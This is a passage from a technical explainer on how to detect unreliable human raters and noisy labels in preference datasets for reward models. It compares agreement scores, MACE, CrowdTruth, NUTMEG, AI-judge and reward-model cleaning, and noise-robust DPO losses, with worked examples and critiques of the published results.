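where $\mathbf{1}[a = T_i]$ is 1 if $a$ is the true label and 0 if it isn't. Nobody knows the true labels or the competences, so the software alternates between them. It guesses the labels, estimates how competent each rater would be if those guesses were right, then guesses again with more weight on the competent raters.

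In the ten-rater example, MACE would take the majority's choice as true on every pair and so count the dissenters as wrong half the time. A rater clicking at random between two options would have the same error rate, so the competence that best fits a dissenter's answers is 0.

CrowdTruth starts from the idea that some disagreement is the fault of the item. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, score raters and items together. An item's quality is the share of rater pairs that agree on it, weighted by the quality scores $w$ of the raters:

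$$Q(u) = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i\,w_j\,s_{ij}(u)}{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i\,w_j}$$

For a task with a single choice, $s_{ij}(u)$ is 1 if raters $i$ and $j$ gave item $u$ the same label and 0 otherwise. A rater's quality is their average pairwise agreement with the other raters, multiplied by the similarity of their labels to the other raters' combined labels. Both measures give less weight to low-quality items. All quality scores start at 1, and the software recalculates them until they stop changing much.

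This method penalizes raters less for disagreeing on ambiguous items, and most when they are in a small minority. As *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) illustrates, a rater who alone disagrees with 19 others loses a lot of their quality score, while raters who split evenly lose much less.

In the example, the contested pairs start with a quality of 0.64, which gives the dissenters some protection. After the first round, however, the dissenters have lower scores and their votes count for less. The contested pairs then look clearer than before, and their quality climbs to 0.83. The final scores resemble those from the other methods (the clicker is an extra person whom the first two columns leave out):

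| Score | Majority rater | Dissenter | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 89% | 56% | 50% |
| Average kappa | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0 |
| MACE competence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CrowdTruth quality | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The labels do contain a clue that separates dissenters from random clickers. The two dissenters match each other on all 100 pairs, whereas two random clickers would match on about half. But their match is only one of the nine comparisons in a dissenter's average agreement, and MACE can't use it because it allows only one true label per item.

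When one true label exists, MACE works well. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks with expert answers, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its competence scores correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with how often each rater was right, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement. Average kappa correlated at 0.70 and 0.80 on two tasks but only 0.13 on the third, where nearly all the labels were the same.

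The benefit to the labels was smaller. Compared with a majority vote, MACE raised accuracy from 90% to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another, and left it at 99% on the third. Hovy and colleagues use the scores to weight raters rather than discard them, but other researchers have used the scores to decide which raters to remove.

### Who gets removed in practice

Testing whether these scores find spammers requires data in which the spammers have already been identified and their labels kept. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and could use only two.

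One was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) flagged 19 of these raters for low-quality work. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about their pay, privacy and working conditions. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) reported it in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. By reading the free-text answers, they identified 40 respondents as spammers, even though the survey was open only to workers with an approval rate of at least 97% on earlier tasks.

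Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by average kappa, MACE and CrowdTruth, then removed more and more of the lowest scorers. They counted how many people each method classified correctly as spammers or genuine raters. Removing nobody classifies 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey respondents correctly, because that many are genuine. A method beats this baseline only if it removes more spammers than genuine people.

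In the survey, no method ever beat the baseline, so in every case at least half of the raters removed were genuine. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat the baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2–4%, which is only a few people. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline as it removed more raters.

They also compared the average label on each item with the average among genuine raters alone. Removing only spammers would bring the two averages closer together, but every method eventually moved them further apart. The researchers conclude that removing under 5% of raters is safest. CrowdTruth widened the gap fastest on DICES, and it reduced the variety of answers more than any other method on both datasets.

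That limit leaves most spammers in the data. A developer could remove only six of the DICES raters, so even a score that identified spammers perfectly would leave 13 of the 19. In the survey, it would leave 30 of the 40 spammers.

Most of the known spammers gave answers that looked like other raters'. The few who stood out tended to give the same answer nearly every time rather than answer at random. This is partly because Aroyo and colleagues identified spammers in DICES by flagging people who gave every conversation the same label or finished suspiciously fast.

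Fleisig and colleagues therefore also simulated spammers, whose behaviour they could control. All three methods were good at finding spammers who clicked at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to find them on both datasets. MACE found every one of them on DICES-350, because it can model a rater who always gives the same answer, but it failed on the survey. Most of the survey questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers matched MACE's estimates of the correct answers perfectly and looked more competent than the genuine respondents.

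The researchers' explanation is that a rater who always gives the same common answer will often match other people. This explains CrowdTruth's failure better than it explains kappa's. Such a rater has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary, because the two match only as often as chance predicts. But kappa between two raters who always give the same answer as each other is 0 divided by 0, and software that counts this as perfect agreement would raise both raters' average kappas. Genuine raters may also have had kappas near 0 on such subjective questions.

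Fixed clicking, such as always picking the first response, is easier to catch in preference data if the developer shuffles the order of the responses. The developer can then find it by counting how often each rater picks each position. With shuffling, fixed clicking does the same damage as random clicking, because the order has nothing to do with the content.

Neither dataset contains preference pairs. Both collect opinions, so Fleisig and colleagues had good reason to treat the genuine raters' average as the target. But in a task with right answers, moving away from that average could be an improvement. The researchers suggest adding other evidence, such as test questions and the time each rater takes. However, workers told Huang and colleagues that when a task has a minimum response time, they often do other things until it has passed, which makes timing weaker evidence.

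### Modelling groups and spam together

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE to use the clue missing from the ten-rater scores. Its model gives each item a true label for each group of raters instead of one overall. A competent rater gives their own group's true label, while a spammer still answers regardless of the item. If the developer entered the two dissenters as a group, NUTMEG would estimate their competence at about 1, while a random clicker's would stay near 0.

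Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% of them in one group and 20% in the other. The raters chose between two labels for each of 500 items, and each item was labelled five times. The researchers varied how often the two groups held opposite opinions, and how often raters ignored their group's opinion and answered at random, up to an average of 25% of the time.

As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, MACE and three other methods became less accurate about the smaller group's opinions. NUTMEG recovered most of those opinions and lost little accuracy on the larger group's. Its estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who used MACE on such data could conclude that the raters were bad at the task when most were competent but had different views.

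The simulation favours NUTMEG because it supplies the model with each rater's group and gives everyone in a group the same opinion, as the model assumes. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was very rare and underestimated it when disagreement was very common.

Small groups also need many more labels. In a version with 10% spam, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to get 92% of opinions right for a group that made up 30% of raters, and would have needed more than 15 for a group that made up 10%. With five labels drawn at random, 59% of items have no label from a group that small. When an item has only one label from the group, it is hard to tell whether it reflects an opinion or a mistake. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise making sure that each group labels enough items, instead of simply collecting more labels.

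A developer must also know which group each rater belongs to, and raters may not report this truthfully. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% of respondents said that questions about age cause them to answer untruthfully, and 42% said the same about gender. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group raters by how they label, but they didn't test this. That method could also group raters who share a bad habit, such as always choosing the longer response.

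Ivey and colleagues tested whether cleaner labels help a trained model by training text classifiers on people's ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They grouped raters by gender, age, race or education, and measured how well each classifier predicted the spread of labels from new raters in each group. NUTMEG's labels produced the best predictions for politeness, ahead of MACE, majority votes and the raw labels. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. The researchers think the groups didn't differ systematically on offensiveness, and that people disagreed for other reasons, such as different views on whether swearing makes a kind remark offensive.

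### Whether raters agree with themselves

A different test is to check whether a rater's own judgements are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should do this before deciding how to combine different people's labels, because some labels record no preference at all. They describe four types of response:

- Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion but has to answer. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions.
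- Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot, and it depends on what stands out at the time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 points and later 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced once and evasive the next time.
- Measurement artifact: the task or the rater's reading of it went wrong. A response that only repeated the prompt got 47 points from someone who gave it 1 on another occasion.
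- Genuine preference: the rater holds a real view, which usually survives repetition and rewording.

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, redesigning questions that produce constructed preferences or artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the shares are weak evidence about PRISM as a whole.

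This kind of test answers a different question from agreement with others. Suppose the ten raters from the earlier example see the same pairs again, once in the same order and once with the responses swapped, and that nobody who reads them changes their mind:

| Rater | Average agreement with others | Same choice, same order | Same choice, order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 89% | 100% | 100% |
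| Dissenter | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The repeats distinguish the dissenters from both kinds of clicker, which measuring agreement couldn't do. But a rater who always chooses the longer response would also pass both tests, so passing them doesn't show that the dissenters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid label.

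Genuine raters don't always repeat their choices either, so the test needs many repeated comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters made the same choice again in only 68% of comparisons. If that rate were typical, a developer who removed anyone repeating fewer than 12 of 20 choices would keep a quarter of the raters who click at random and remove 16% of the genuine ones. With 100 repeated comparisons and the same 60% cut-off, both error rates would fall to about 3%.

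Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their costing example, each rater judges 2,000 items, so repeating 5% gives 100 repeats per rater and adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeating 5% would give too few repeats for raters who label only a few hundred pairs.

### The link between inconsistency and leniency

The most striking result from Ghafouri and colleagues uses a less direct measure of consistency. It comes from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, who asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. These raters didn't see the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

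$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

A value near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within one theme as across requests picked at random. Raters with higher values gave lower harm ratings on average (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher than the other half.

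Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency isn't random noise. Filtering them out would therefore make the labels stricter.

But a rater whose scores vary within a theme isn't necessarily inconsistent. Li and colleagues wrote requests at every level of harm, from clearly benign to clearly dangerous. A lenient rater who objects only to the worst request in each theme will give very different scores within it, while a strict rater who objects to nearly every request will give similar ones. The measure could therefore make lenient raters look inconsistent even if they would repeat every score exactly.

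The same data include more direct evidence that raters' scores were unstable. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't use these pairs to decide which raters to filter out.

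To see how filtering would change the labels, they repeatedly drew five raters per request and checked whether most of them scored the request above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests. Their detailed results show 17 flips when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Together these make 28 out of 150 requests, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine the two. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

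Even an 11% flip rate would be high, but 64% of the requests in PluriHarms were written to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can flip the majority verdict. Flips would probably be rarer in an ordinary dataset. A flip also doesn't show that the verdict improved, because nobody knows which verdicts were correct.

Screening raters by background wouldn't help. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures, and found only tiny effects. Differences between raters made up about 11% of the variation that their statistical model left unexplained, while differences between harm themes made up about half. If inconsistency depends more on the question than on the rater, rewriting questions may reduce it more than replacing raters would.

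### What removal could do to a reward model

None of these studies trained a reward model. Ivey and colleagues trained text classifiers, while Hovy, Dumitrache, Fleisig, Ghafouri and their colleagues worked only with labels and scores. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the effect on reward models is an open question.

If 15% of raters click at random and the rest are always right, about 7.5% of labels are wrong, and 10,000 labels are as useful as roughly 7,200 correct ones. Removing only the random clickers would leave 8,500 correct labels. Failing to remove any of them therefore loses about 15% of the useful data, which the developer can replace by collecting more labels.

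Removing the two dissenters from the ten-rater example raises the share of labels for the majority's choice on contested pairs from 80% to 100%. With the original labels, a well-fitted reward model would have scored that choice 1.39 points higher than the alternative. With unanimous labels, training keeps pushing the two scores apart, and more labels from the remaining eight raters would only reinforce this. As with dropping contested pairs, whether this helps depends on whether the dissenters were mistaken or wanted something different. Held-out accuracy won't settle that question if the developer removes the same raters from the test set, because a reward model that always scores the majority's choice higher would then match 100% of the labels instead of 90%.

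## Cleaning labels with reward models and AI judges

Most preference pairs have only one label, so the developer can't compare it with other raters' labels. A model can check the label cheaply instead. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o could check the roughly 160,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF for about $350.

The model scores both responses, and the developer flags the pair if the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. The developer then either removes the flagged pairs or flips them. The scores usually come from one of these sources:

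- Reward gap: the developer trains several reward models on the dataset itself, subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, and averages the result across the models. The pairs with the lowest averages are the suspects.
- Committee: several public reward models vote on each pair. The developer flags it if most of them, or all of them, prefer the rejected response.
- Single AI judge: a language model grades both responses, for example from 1 to 10.

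### Whether to remove or flip

If a developer flips the label on every flagged pair, every label matches the cleaning model's choice, and the raters' labels no longer make any difference. If the developer removes the flagged pairs instead, only the pairs on which the rater and the model agree remain.

Suppose 25% of the raters' labels are wrong and the model's mistakes are independent of theirs. The last two columns show how many correct labels 10,000 pairs are worth after cleaning, using the earlier rule that a label with accuracy $a$ is worth $(2a-1)^2$ of a correct one. Without cleaning, the pairs are worth 2,500 correct labels.

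| Model's accuracy | Pairs flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong | Correct after removing | Correct after flipping | Worth after removing | Worth after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 43% | 38% | 85% | 65% | 2,800 | 900 |
| 75% | 38% | 50% | 90% | 75% | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 85% | 33% | 65% | 94% | 85% | 5,300 | 4,900 |
| 95% | 28% | 86% | 98% | 95% | 6,800 | 8,100 |

Removing the labels that a model disagrees with works better than flipping them until the model's accuracy reaches about 88%. Removal can help even if the model is less accurate than the raters, because two independent opinions that match are more likely to be right than either one alone. Flipping labels with such a model makes them worse.

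Real models and raters probably make some of the same mistakes. If both favour long answers, they will agree on some wrong labels, and cleaning won't correct them.

### First attempts on HH-RLHF

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their reward gaps for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

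They sorted the pairs by reward gap, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups produced much better models.

This shows that the labels with the lowest gaps contradict the rest of the dataset, but not that they are wrong. The method picks out labels that oppose what the reward models learned from the other pairs, so a model trained only on those labels will do badly on ordinary ones. Correct labels from a consistent minority of raters could give the same result. GPT-4's judgments are more independent evidence. In the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the labels on the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54% on pairs with gaps near zero, and 96% on the 500 pairs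 with the highest gaps.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the whole dataset, with and without cleaning. The model trained on uncleaned data did better on the original validation labels, while those trained on cleaned data were steadier on the same set relabelled by GPT-4. The researchers conclude that the first model had overfitted to label errors, but the others may simply have moved closer to GPT-4's preferences. The reward models trained on cleaned data also made PPO training more stable. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, and less clearly so on ordinary requests.

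Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked into why models and raters disagree. They had eight public reward models vote on HH-RLHF. None of the eight agreed with the label on 7% of pairs, and only one to three did on another 19%. Three people then judged 160 of the pairs and explained their choices, with the option of saying that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers found six sources of unreliable labels:

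- The original rater made a mistake.
- The question was a matter of taste, such as where to go on holiday.
- People cared about different qualities. Some preferred a direct answer and others a follow-up question.
- People cared about the same qualities but set different standards for them.
- Both responses were harmful.
- Both responses were false or irrelevant.

Flipping labels fixes only mistakes. Mistakes made up 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and most of the new judges disagreed with the label.

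Yeh and colleagues therefore flipped labels that no reward model supported, removed pairs from the harmlessness half of the dataset if only one to three models supported the label, and kept everything else. In 100 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, a policy trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data. They also report that accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each policy on its own version of the test set, so cleaner test labels could account for much of the gain.

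Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested flipping by itself in *RLTHF*. They trained a reward model on the original human labels and flipped every pair where it scored the rejected response above the preferred one, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a Reddit summary dataset. They then trained policies with DPO and measured their win rates against the starting model. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the second increase could easily be chance.

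In the rest of the paper, Xu and colleagues treat the flipped labels as correct. Their main claim is that an AI judge needs human labels on only 6–7% of pairs to match full human labelling. But a reward model had already edited those human labels, which probably made them easier for another reward model to learn. Even so, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 87.7% with these labels, whereas five rounds of automatic cleaning without them raised it only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

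### Thirteen methods compared

For PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li applied 13 cleaning methods to HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH), UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses in each cleaned dataset, then trained it further with DPO.

Eight of the methods look for wrong labels in the ways described above. Two others ignore the labels and select complex or varied prompts. The remaining three use a "difficulty" score, which compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt. The table shows the average score that each policy's responses received from a gold reward model:

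| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Single judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Single judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
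| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Varied prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
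| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Five methods have one version that removes flagged pairs and another that flips their labels, and removing did better than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removing the pairs flagged by a majority of the six-model committee gave the highest score on every dataset.

Yeh and Li also tried majority removal with other training algorithms. Excluding rDPO, which the next section covers, majority removal raised the average reward in 22 of 24 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The worst exception was contrastive preference optimization (CPO) on HelpSteer2, where the reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305. Yet when GPT-4o compared that policy with the one trained on uncleaned data, the policy trained on cleaned data won or tied 70.5% of the time. Many ties or a few terrible responses could explain the discrepancy, but a developer who looked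 at only one of the two results would get the wrong impression.

With four other base models, majority removal raised the reward in every test on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight tests on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Both datasets with reliable gains contain many harmful requests. Yeh and colleagues had found that both responses were bad in many pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.

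The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to explain. Removing only the pairs that the whole committee flagged cut the reward from 6.318 to 3.273, but removing every pair that a majority flagged, which includes the unanimous ones, raised it to 8.478. If the flagged pairs were harming training, removing the most suspicious ones should have helped at least a little. Repeated training runs would show whether the difference is real.

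### Correct labels or better prompts?

On HH-RLHF, the method that selects complex prompts without using the labels had the highest win-tie rate, 76.0%, while keeping only 6,000 prompts from a training set of 160,800 pairs. Majority removal reached 70.5%. With 200 test prompts, the difference could be chance, but a large gain evidently doesn't require finding wrong labels.

Majority removal may also work by discarding poor prompts. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Many of the flagged prompts were greetings, vague questions or requests for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were correct, which helps explain why flipping labels did badly.

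Cleaning also affects the policy before DPO starts. Removing a pair takes its chosen response out of the imitation stage, and flipping the pair replaces that response with the rejected one. Part of the gain could therefore come from imitating better responses rather than learning better preferences.

The main table has no random-removal baseline, so the effect of having fewer pairs is also unknown. For the reward-gap and difficulty-gap methods, Yeh and Li tried removing or flipping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs and reported the best result, which gave these methods four attempts while the uncleaned data had one.

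On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates between 58% and 69%, but only three raised the average reward. Ties count as successes, so a 60% rate there may well mean no improvement.

Yeh and Li argue that a committee does better than a single judge because it is more likely to remove pairs with two equally harmful responses, on which its members' votes are mixed. But if models vote at random on these pairs, a committee is less likely than a single judge to remove them. At least four of six models would oppose the label 34% of the time, while one judge would do so 50% of the time.

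A more serious problem is that reward models both cleaned the data and scored the policies. The gold reward model wasn't on the committee, but it was closely related to models that were. *Skywork-Reward-V2* traces most of the leading public reward models to the same few base models and training datasets. Its list of related models includes the gold model and models from the developers of at least four of the six committee members. The policies could therefore have gained reward by learning preferences that these reward models share.

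Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other gold models. One belongs to the same series as a committee member. The other, OffsetBias, isn't listed as related to any committee member, and it also scored majority removal above no cleaning on all four datasets. This makes it less likely that the whole gain is an artefact, although OffsetBias could still share some of the committee's biases.

### Dividing the work between people and models

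*Skywork-Reward-V2* started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People labelled a small part of the data, and models used those labels to judge the rest.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Raters checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run code. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Several language models then labelled many more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. After each round, the developers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human labels. They then selected new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong for labelling in the next round.

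The second stage needed no new human labels. The developers trained a "gold" reward model only on pairs that people had verified. They kept a pair if this model agreed with its existing label and so did either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models.

An experiment on an early version with 16 million pairs separates the effects of human guidance, removal and flipping. The scores are averages over public reward-model benchmarks:

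| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, with rejected labels flipped and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Same, with rejected labels flipped and added back | 70.5 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, flipping labels added four points to the gain from filtering. Flipping puts back prompts that the filter had removed, so better prompts can't explain its advantage over filtering alone. This is better evidence for correcting labels than anything in PrefCleanBench, although the added pairs may also have contributed to the gain. Without human guidance, flipping made almost no difference.

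A check with human judges suggests why. The developers sampled pairs that different reward models would have kept or flipped, and asked people whether they agreed:

| Model making the decision | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier public reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

A flipped label is worth about 4% of a correct one if 60% of flips are right, and about 70% if 92% are right. At 60%, a developer therefore loses almost nothing by removing those pairs instead. One of the two earlier models is a previous version of a member of Yeh and Li's committee, which may be another reason flipping did so badly in their benchmark. The figures for the new models could be too high if the people in this check followed the same guidelines as the raters whose labels were used to train the gold model.

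Human raters didn't help much unless they had good tools. In a single round, filtering with language models alone raised the benchmark average by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the average by 0.9 points more than using them without examples.

In another test, the developers varied what they gave the raters. The average rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had guidelines written for each pair, and to 74.2 under the full protocol. The three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before curation, so the first gain, of 0.4 points, could be chance. A second rater may add little if neither rater can check the facts.

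These results measure the reward model. The developers also trained policies with the finished reward models, and those policies did better than ones trained with the developers' older reward models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 40.9 over four chat benchmarks with the new reward model and 34.4 with the old one. But the old and new reward models differed in much more than cleaning, and the comparison doesn't include a policy trained with a reward model built from the uncurated pairs.

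### When a committee overrules the raters

Suppose 1,000 raters each label one pair with a plain response and a friendly one, and the pairs are otherwise alike. Of these raters, 600 choose the plain response. Every member of the committee ranks the friendly one higher, so the committee flags those 600 labels as wrong.

If the developer flips the 600 labels that the committee rejects, all 1,000 labels favour the friendly response. If the developer removes them, the remaining 400 all favour it too. The committee decides which labels are kept, so in this case removal reverses the majority as completely as flipping does, even though it may seem more cautious. The reward model would then learn the committee's preference, and the raters would appear to agree perfectly.

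Adding reward models to a committee doesn't help if they learned from similar data. A committee of models that overrate length, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, would flag many labels that favour a concise answer. Cleaning with reward models trained on the same dataset avoids importing an outside preference, but it favours whatever most raters already preferred.

The developers of these methods recognise part of the problem. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning can remove minority viewpoints. *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that not all the pairs it discarded were wrong, and that its detailed guidelines may fail to capture minority preferences.

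Before cleaning a dataset, a developer could have new raters judge a sample of the flagged pairs without seeing the original label or the committee's vote. If most of them agree with the original raters, cleaning would replace human preferences with the committee's biases. Yeh and colleagues instead suggest that when every reward model contradicts a label, the rater should look at the pair again and decide whether to change the label.

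## Training losses that tolerate label errors

To clean a dataset, a developer has to judge every pair separately, and some of those judgements will be wrong. With a noise-robust loss, the developer instead keeps all the labels and changes the training objective to allow for the share that are probably wrong.

### Three corrections for a known flip rate

Suppose the developer knows that random errors have flipped a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Let the margin $\Delta$ be the reward of the response marked as chosen minus the reward of the other. The ordinary loss is $L(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$. If the label is wrong, the correct loss is $L(-\Delta)$, with the two responses swapped.

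Label smoothing averages the two, weighted by how likely the label is to be right or wrong:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,L(-\Delta)$$

Mitchell applied this to DPO in 2023 under the name cDPO. A later method, rDPO, subtracts the swapped loss instead:

$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,L(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The minus sign makes the errors cancel on average. If the correct label gives a margin of $\Delta$, the dataset contains that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the flipped one with probability $\varepsilon$. In the expected loss, the $L(-\Delta)$ terms cancel, which leaves

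$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L(\Delta) = L(\Delta)$$

A mixture likelihood starts from the probability of seeing this label at all, whether because it is correct or because an error flipped it:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

In an example pair, the margin is 2 and the flip rate is 0.2. The model gives the chosen response an 88% chance of being preferred, so $L(2)$ is 0.13 and $L(-2)$ is 2.13.

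| Loss | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −log 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Label smoothing | 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Unbiased | (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13) / 0.6 | −0.54 |
| Mixture | −log(0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12) | 0.32 |

The unbiased loss of −0.54 for a correctly labeled pair offsets the loss of 2.79 when the same pair has the wrong label. The average, 0.8 × −0.54 + 0.2 × 2.79, is 0.13, the loss that correct labels would have produced.

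Since $L(-\Delta) = L(\Delta) + \Delta$, label smoothing adds $\varepsilon\Delta$ to the ordinary loss, which penalises large margins. The unbiased loss instead subtracts $\varepsilon\Delta/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which rewards them, although both methods are meant to handle the same errors.

Suppose 95% of raters prefer response A and random flips reduce its share of the labels to 77%. With enough data, the ordinary loss learns 77%. The unbiased and mixture losses both undo the dilution:

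$$p = \frac{p' - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.77 - 0.2}{0.6} = 0.95$$

Here $p'$ is A's share of the labels and $p$ is the corrected share. Label smoothing weakens the preference a second time, to 66%. It is more useful against overconfidence. If a model can memorise a pair that has only one label, ordinary training keeps pushing the two rewards apart, whereas training with smoothing at 0.2 stops doing so at a margin of 1.39.

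### What happens to a suspicious label

The losses differ most on a pair that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare them by how strongly each pushes the margin up, which is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. If $p$ is now the probability that the model gives the chosen response, the ordinary push is $1-p$. Smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from it, and the unbiased loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The mixture multiplies it by

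$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 0.2, the pushes are:

| Margin | Ordinary | Smoothing | Unbiased | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |

At a margin of −5, the model gives the label a very low probability of being correct, but the unbiased loss still pushes harder towards that label than ordinary training would. This works on average, because the correct labels on similar pairs get the same extra push and outnumber the wrong ones. But a large network that can memorise individual pairs may fit each label separately, including the wrong ones. The unbiased loss also has no minimum on a single pair, since raising the margin always lowers it.

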